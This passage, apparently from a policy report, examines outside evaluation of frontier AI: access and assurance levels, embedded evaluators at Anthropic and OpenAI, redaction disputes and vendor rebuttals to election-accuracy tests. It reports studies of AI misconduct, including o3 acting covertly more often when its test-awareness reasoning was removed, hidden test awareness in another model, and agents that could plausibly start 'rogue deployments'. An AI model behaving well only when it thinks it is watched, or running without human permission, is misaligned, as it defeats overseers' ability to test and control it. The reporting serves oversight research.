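Even with full legal and technical protection, a tester could find in June that the version of the agent from March no longer exists. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often needed continual access to an unchanging model and more detail than its final answer, such as the scores it gives to possible tokens. They also wanted to know whether the model, a filter or the app had blocked a request. A safe harbour wouldn't provide any of this. Longpre and colleagues see it as a precondition for earlier, deeper or subsidised access, which vendors would have to offer separately.

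Even with a safe harbour, testers can run only the tests they can afford. If each booking costs a dollar in fees, running 100 tasks four times in March and four times in June costs $800. Anthropic's $1,000 credit would cover that, but it works only through the programming interface, not in the Claude app. Testing five vendors' agents this way would cost $4,000, not counting pay for building the dummy hotel site or checking the results.

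## What access do invited evaluators get, and on what terms?

Invited evaluators can get access that customers can't buy, such as the model's hidden reasoning, versions without safety filters and records of the vendor's own tests. The vendor usually decides what to share and for how long. Most arrangements cover a model during training or shortly before launch, so many of them end before the first unannounced update.

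### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the vendor tells them about it, and how much time they have. It proposes three levels, each including everything in the level below.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can send inputs, read outputs and the model's raw reasoning, switch off the filters, and use a "helpful-only" version that the vendor hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The vendor also gives them the system prompt and tells them whether its own tests produced conflicting results. At Level 2, evaluators also get logprobs and the filters' responses, and they can control how the software picks tokens and fine-tune the model on their own data. Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients (numbers that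 show how a small change to each weight would affect the output), the vendor's full test reports, and the design of its harness.

| Access level | A question evaluators can answer | A question they can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did a filter refuse this request, or did the model? | Would a little extra training bring out a dangerous ability? |
| 2 | Does extra training bring out a dangerous ability? | Does the model recognise tests without mentioning it in its reasoning? |
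| 3 | Do the model's activations show signs that it recognises a test? | Will customers get the same product next month? |

The EU's Code of Practice tells signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which it says can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to their three levels of access, but warn that a vendor could follow best practice and still not comply with the Code. In January 2026 they judged that vendors could already offer Level 2 safely. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried Level 3's white-box access, a full view of the model's internals, on a closed model.

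All three levels allow evaluators at least 20 business days, which the Code gives as appropriate for most tests. Vendors have often allowed much less. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is too short for Level 1. Three weeks or less is usually enough to find obvious problems using existing tests, but not to design new tests or rerun failed ones. However, the vendor may keep changing the model during a longer test, so evaluators may spend 20 days on a version quite different from the one released.

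The levels suit tests for dangerous capabilities better than tests of everyday agents. An evaluator trying to learn why an agent books non-refundable rooms would probably learn more from the harness's design than from gradients, but both are at Level 3. OpenAI writes that performance depends on the model, the environment and the setup around the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that Level 1 may be enough when a vendor makes a minor update to an existing model, but that helps only if the vendor tells the evaluators about the update.

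### Why evaluators want to see inside the model

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, run jointly with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert, disobedient actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with standard black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, and so would have measured only the 13.2% rate in the first comparison.

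Reading the reasoning isn't always enough to detect test awareness either. Anthropic looked for signs of it in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found awareness that the model hadn't written down at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that it had written down. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in two of its models, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

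Apollo Research proposes a rule of parity. If a vendor's own staff used a method in their tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the vendor can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this rule, but the results from Anthropic's own staff support Apollo's case. The rule would also be fairly easy to apply, because vendors often describe their internal methods when they release a model.

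### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an evaluation report need to know what access the evaluators had and how far to trust their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies.

| Assurance level | Time and rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of API tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
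| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's capability tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring system itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

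The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they think nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4. Several contributors work for organisations that perform evaluations, including METR, Apollo and the nonprofit Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. However, the researchers acknowledge that a Level 1 engagement, the cheapest kind, wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

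Level 1 offers little protection against silent updates. At Level 2, auditors check that the models they examined are the ones the company has deployed, for example by recording a statistical signature of each model's outputs and looking for it in the live product. At Level 3, automated monitoring runs for years, and a certificate is no longer valid when something important changes.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. An audit of the hotel-booking agent might be valid for one system prompt, one set of tools and one split of traffic between models. If the vendor then moved half the bookings to a cheaper model, the audit would lapse that day, provided someone outside the company could see the change.

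At the researchers' prices, a short Level 1 audit after each of GPT-4o's five major updates in about a year would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million in total. The cost of a year of continuous monitoring is in the same range.

### Tests before release

The most familiar arrangement is a short test before launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints. METR measured the length of tasks the model could complete, and SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI also gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation takes the vendor almost no effort and reveals no secrets, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

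Government institutes have had deeper access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their filters. The companies also shared details of how the filters worked, their known weaknesses and the scores they gave to particular texts. A tester can use the scores to see how close a blocked wording came to getting through, which an ordinary user can't tell from a refusal.

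Neither kind of test is strong evidence of how the product will behave a few months later. If major updates arrive at random at GPT-4o's rate of five a year, the chance of at least one in the three months after a test is 71% (1 − e^(−5/4)). An institute that tests several versions of a filter learns how the vendor improved it during development, but it would have to test again after launch to find out whether the vendor had loosened it.

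### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that each leading AI company should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month, according to *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Anthropic also says it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

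Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own results, though Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Results that depend on Anthropic's internal tools are hard for anyone else to repeat.

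METR's reports from 5 November show what this kind of access makes possible. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave the evaluators the private version of its August risk report and extensive other internal data. The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators who saw only the public report would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

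*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the arrangement began, argued that it would not restrain the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that METR's only authority over Anthropic is what Anthropic grants and can withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report. But METR doesn't need authority to publish a disagreement, as it did in November, and a company that ended its access soon afterwards would face questions about why.

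Amodei's word "ongoing" implies that METR's access will continue after each release. Someone with Anthropic's deployment records in April 2026 could have dated all three changes that made Claude Code worse. But METR's November reports are about automated research and catastrophic risk, and an evaluator could do that work well without looking at a coding agent's default settings.

### OpenAI's four assessors

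On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published its priorities for outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity, and to check whether its teams kept to the conditions in them. It also wants tests of its safeguards with grey-box access, a partial view of the system's internals. The priority most relevant to agents is authorised testing under realistic conditions, to see how agents behave when they meet access controls and monitoring.

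On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing the model's internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
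| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | Access to checkpoints and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI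 Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

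These restrictions could matter a lot. An evaluator who had every test score but no conversations would probably have missed the expert testers' unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o. Apollo's four months would be long enough for Assurance Level 2, but that level also calls for interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as voluntary work with credible partners but says they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

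OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the four was set up to monitor ChatGPT after a release. Transluce will publish findings only on released models, because its agreement bars it from publishing results on internal ones. However, it is examining the quality of OpenAI's tests, and its pilot ends after six weeks. It plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes internal deployment, where OpenAI's staff use models before or instead of the public. Apollo could therefore find a problem that later reaches customers, but it wouldn't necessarily know if an update brought the problem back.

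### The open letter's five conditions

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter of 18 September. Some signatories, such as the head of Transluce, run organisations that hope to be embedded. The letter sets five minimum conditions, and Transluce's published terms are detailed enough to compare with them.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
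|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment |
| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements | OpenAI chose four, with different subjects |
| Evaluators can publish their methods, terms and findings and speak to the board, with only limited, temporary redactions | Transluce can publish its terms and reach a board committee, but can't publish results on internal models |
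| Companies don't retaliate, and evaluators' funding survives a critical report | Transluce doesn't describe any such protection |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do similar work | Not met, by Transluce's own account |

The letter asks companies to let evaluators examine deployment practices and serious incidents as well as models, so it also covers the period after release. But none of its five conditions sets how long access should last. A company could meet all five by giving evaluators six weeks of access, then change the product after that access ends.

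Its signatories also say that embedded evaluation should supplement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it. The two complement each other because a team inside the company can learn why an agent changed, while researchers using an ordinary customer account can see how the change affected customers.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of turning such conditions into rules. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The vendor must give evaluators enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. Where relevant, evaluators should also get system prompts, earlier test results and known weaknesses. The vendor must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR,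 Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the vendor or its direct competitors. Someone who left the vendor last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there. Scientific journals usually also ask about past interests, and *PNAS* covers the previous 48 months.

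AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but Goodfire could keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman makes similar complaints about evaluators' friends and relatives, and about donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

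Future access may be the hardest conflict of interest to deal with. Nearly every invited evaluator wants to be invited again, and the vendor can decide not to. Disclosing the conflict doesn't help much, because every report would carry the same warning. The letter's condition on retaliation partly addresses the problem, but it mainly covers lawsuits and funding.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, about the industry ties of the Forum's members, people involved with the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1's independence rules. His second post explains why those rules didn't satisfy him. His examples show that the checklist can miss a conflict of interest, but not that a conflict changed a finding, so he goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". METR also disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is where Bak-Coleman found them. Still, readers shouldn't have to rely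 on evaluators to disclose more than the standard requires.

The simplest fix would be to ask about jobs, consulting and offers over the past few years. Banning everyone with such a history would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because they learned about them at the companies that build them. Evaluators could adapt a rule from American cardiology societies, which let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Under a similar rule, a recent OpenAI employee could help METR build its tests while others wrote the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between vendors and auditors, and OpenAI lists them among the protocols for its pilots.

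### Compulsory access in Europe

All these arrangements depend on the vendor's consent, but under the AI Act the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without it. The Commission can do this when the vendor's documents aren't enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, vendors that refuse have risked a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

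The Commission can use this power long after a model's release, so it could inspect an updated version a year later, but in practice it needs a reason to look. A new router setting that made a hotel agent less reliable would hardly count as a systemic risk, and the vendor might never mention it in its documents.

The Code of Practice has a more useful provision for monitoring over time. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators access after release to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning. Evaluators could compare these with the ordinary version to narrow down the cause of a change. Suppose both versions answered a set of harmless medical questions in March, but in June the ordinary version refuses a fifth of them while the other still answers them all. The vendor has probably tightened a filter or another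 safeguard. If both versions get worse at the same questions, a change to the underlying model is more likely. This works only if the vendor updates both versions together, because an old copy of the version with fewer safeguards wouldn't reflect changes to the model customers use.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Vendors have real security reasons to limit access. Attackers who can't break into an AI company may try its evaluators, which are much smaller. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up substantial credit on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security. But it called both incidents near misses, and they happened months before its staff began working inside Anthropic.

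Evaluators' own computers can also be a weak point when the agents they test can hack. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests after incidents involving Claude, then set security requirements for the evaluators who resumed testing, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

Deeper access can reveal trade secrets even when nobody steals anything. For example, an evaluator who sees a model's scores for every possible token can work out how many internal numbers the model computes them from, which is a clue to its size. If a model computes scores for 100,000 tokens from 8,000 internal numbers, the complete sets of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts the evaluator sends. The evaluator can count those ways after collecting somewhat more than 8,000 sets. An evaluator who works for several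 vendors could also pass on know-how unintentionally.

Vendors can reduce these risks without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything evaluators open, and interfaces that let evaluators study activations while the weights stay on the vendor's servers. They note that other industries already let inspectors read sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly brought evaluators into their offices and supplied the equipment.

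On-site testing protects the vendor's secrets better than the evaluator's. A vendor can usually see what runs on its own computers, and private test questions lose their value if the vendor can train on them. If Transluce uses its own tests at OpenAI, it may have to write new ones before it can fairly test the next model.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't inspect, could hide the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the vendor. The vendor loads the model in encrypted form, the evaluator loads the questions, and the enclave releases only the results they have agreed to share, such as a score for each category. Both sides have to trust the maker of the chip. Existing systems also require everyone to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become faster and less laborious before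 anyone can rely on them for large models.

For the hotel agent, an evaluator could leave 100 private booking tasks and a simulated hotel site in the enclave and rerun the tasks every month after the visit ends. The vendor would have to load the live model, prompt and harness each time, and the evaluator would need proof that it had. A fall in the score would then be good evidence that the product had changed, and the vendor still wouldn't know which bookings to fix for the next test.

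## How do vendors contest or restrict what evaluators publish?

Vendors have little control over what an uninvited evaluator publishes. They can close the evaluator's account, but the results are often already public by then, so they mostly respond by disputing the test. Invited evaluators sign agreements, many of which let the vendor remove information from the report before publication.

### Common rebuttals to outside tests

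Suppose a consumer group reports that a hotel-booking agent ignored the customer's spending limit in 12 of 100 bookings. The vendor could reply in several ways.

| Rebuttal | What the vendor might say | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong interface | The group used the programming interface, but the app asks before it spends | The same bookings through both interfaces in the same week |
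| Outdated version | The group tested in March, and customers now have a newer version | Dated transcripts, and the same bookings on the current version |
| Unrealistic prompts | Customers don't word their requests like that | The failure rate on a random sample of real requests |
| Already fixed | An update on 3 June solved the problem | The original bookings and new ones of the same kind, all run after the update |

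In each of these replies, the vendor disputes whether the result applies to customers today, not whether the agent overspent. Any of the replies can be correct. The vendor is usually best placed to show that one is, because it knows which safeguards run on which interface, when each update went out and what customers type. A rebuttal without figures is a reason to check the result, but not enough to reject it.

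It is awkward for a vendor that doesn't announce its updates to reply that an evaluator tested an outdated version, since the evaluator couldn't have known that the version had changed. The vendor also concedes that customers had the faulty version until the update.

Vendors have dismissed tests of election information for using the wrong interface since at least 2024. That January, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models through the vendors' developer interfaces. They rated half of the answers inaccurate, the organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. According to PBS, four of the five models wrongly said that Nevadans couldn't register to vote in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they came from a developer interface. The organisers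 acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

Proof News, a news outlet that had helped run the test, then tried a handful of the questions in the companies' consumer products. Its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but not wrong, unlike the answers from the same companies' developer interfaces. Meta AI replied to every question about voting with a link to a government website. Meta's objection was therefore largely sound for its own chatbot. However, Proof News had already shared these questions with the companies, which could have prepared for them, so new questions would have been a fairer check.

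### The 2026 midterm election test

Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

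In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported vendors' replies to a nonprofit's test. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

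Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle, because its interfaces have had different safeguards before. In 2024, Anthropic's Alex Sanderford told Proof News that the company would add election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer interface later.

Web search could also make a large difference, because a model that doesn't search relies on its training data, which may contain last year's deadline. For the midterms, Anthropic tested Claude on more than 600 prompts about candidates, voting procedures, dates and similar subjects. Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. If Dewey Digital had run Claude without search, the error rate could have been much higher than users of the app would see.

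But those percentages measure how often Claude searched, not how often it was right. Dewey Digital also counted 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer across the seven products, so most answers probably did draw on web pages. The average doesn't show whether Claude's answers through the developer interface were among them.

The nonprofit's repeat was the right way to settle the question, and the result went against Anthropic. If Claude makes about as many mistakes on the web as through the developer interface, missing safeguards can't explain most of them. A larger repeat would rule out that explanation more firmly. If Claude had got ten of 30 repeated questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 19% to 51%, and the app could still be much better than the developer interface. With 100 wrong answers to 300 questions, the interval would be about 28%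 to 39%.

Anthropic said that safeguards "may have been" inactive. It could have given a more precise answer than anyone else, because it can find out which safeguards were inactive and run the same questions with and without them.

The objection also applies only to Claude, so the nonprofit's general finding would hold even if Anthropic were completely right. If each product answered the same number of questions, the seven error rates add up to 7 × 13.9 = 97.3 points, including about 33.3 from Claude. The other six would then average (97.3 − 33.3) / 6, or about 10.7%.

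Microsoft gave an "already fixed" reply and didn't dispute that a quarter of Copilot's October answers were wrong or outdated. To check the fix, a tester would need both the original questions and new ones. Suppose Copilot got 25 of 100 questions wrong in October, and now gets five of the same 100 wrong but 20 of 100 new ones. Microsoft would have fixed the published examples without doing much about the underlying problem. The drop from 25 to 20 could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about six points. Many of the original questions also went out of date on polling day, so anyone who checks Copilot now has to write new ones about later elections.

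A vendor would have had a weak case for calling the voting questions unrealistic, because the researchers copied them word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, which are good evidence of what people search for. People may write longer questions to a chatbot, though, and mention their county or situation, which could make the answers better or worse. Other parts of the test are easier to criticise, such as the questions that repeated attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, but those questions don't affect the error rates for questions about how to vote.

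Testers can avoid the interface dispute by using the consumer products from the start, as the nonprofit States United did in two rounds of tests in 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete. The drawback is that testers have to type in every question by hand when a vendor's terms forbid automating the app.

### Negotiations over invited evaluators' reports

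In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

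The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since begun assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have had to choose between them if such a ban had applied to whole organisations.

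In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

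Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve reports by newer evaluators until they are familiar with its models, which gives it editorial control over those reports in the meantime. Reuters' sources were anonymous and described negotiating positions, which the final contracts may not reflect, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what they said.

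According to Stan's summary of a contract that Reuters saw, the contract states that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, those evaluators have more freedom to publish than METR had in its November work on Anthropic.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

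Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

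The stated reason for the redactions in METR's report is plausible, because the best evidence that a company has doubled its pace may be a description of the method that doubled it, which a competitor would want to read. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Outsiders can't tell how closely METR's redactions followed the stated reason, but another evaluator or a government institute could check by reading both the redacted and unredacted versions.

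To show readers how much was left out, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also described all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't form their own interpretation, so they have to accept METR's or ignore it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a related argument about outside assessment in general. The study of whether humans could lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor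 could verify. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgments. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because readers know what rules the accountant applied, but no such rules exist yet for deciding how much AI has sped up a laboratory.

In October Anthropic had presented outside evaluation as a substitute for publishing everything itself. Evaluators would see the confidential material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In this case the public got the conclusions but not most of the best evidence. This met the literal terms of Amodei's pledge, which concerned key findings.

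The redaction right hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

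A vendor's right to redact "any non-public information" would seriously obstruct research on silent updates. Suppose the hotel agent's vendor has that right, and an evaluator inside the company learns that on 3 June the vendor began sending half of all bookings to a cheaper model. Because the vendor never announced the change, it can remove the date and the cause from the evaluator's report. The evaluator could still report that the agent had become worse and that the vendor had withheld the explanation.

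### What evaluators leave out themselves

Evaluators may also soften a report without any request from the vendor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this. METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and had access to the companies' most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

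The companies formally had less control over this report than over some of METR's earlier ones, which METR had to submit for approval. They could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR also let any company leave the project silently before approving the use of its information. The companies with the most embarrassing results would have the strongest reason to leave, and readers couldn't tell if one had. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so a report with no such note may still be missing details outsiders would want to see. METR says several interesting details were removed this way.

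METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might have found those the most useful part. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

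Cutting weak claims is good practice, and it distorts a report only if the writers are stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. METR doesn't say whether they were. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no evidence that it suppressed a major finding. Still, its account suggests that a vendor can influence a report without using any contractual right, because the evaluator hopes to work with the vendor again. An uninvited tester is tempted to exaggerate problems instead, since alarming results get more attention than reassuring ones.

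### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

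The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

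Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important about safety, and a company can enforce the rule without objecting to the concern the employee raised. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to say, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way.

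The dismissals could affect later evaluations whichever account is right. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to share may now decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible.

### Do vendors act on outside findings?

Even a finding that survives rebuttal and redaction can have no effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that AI companies had acted on outsiders' findings.

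Researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those, or 86.0%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

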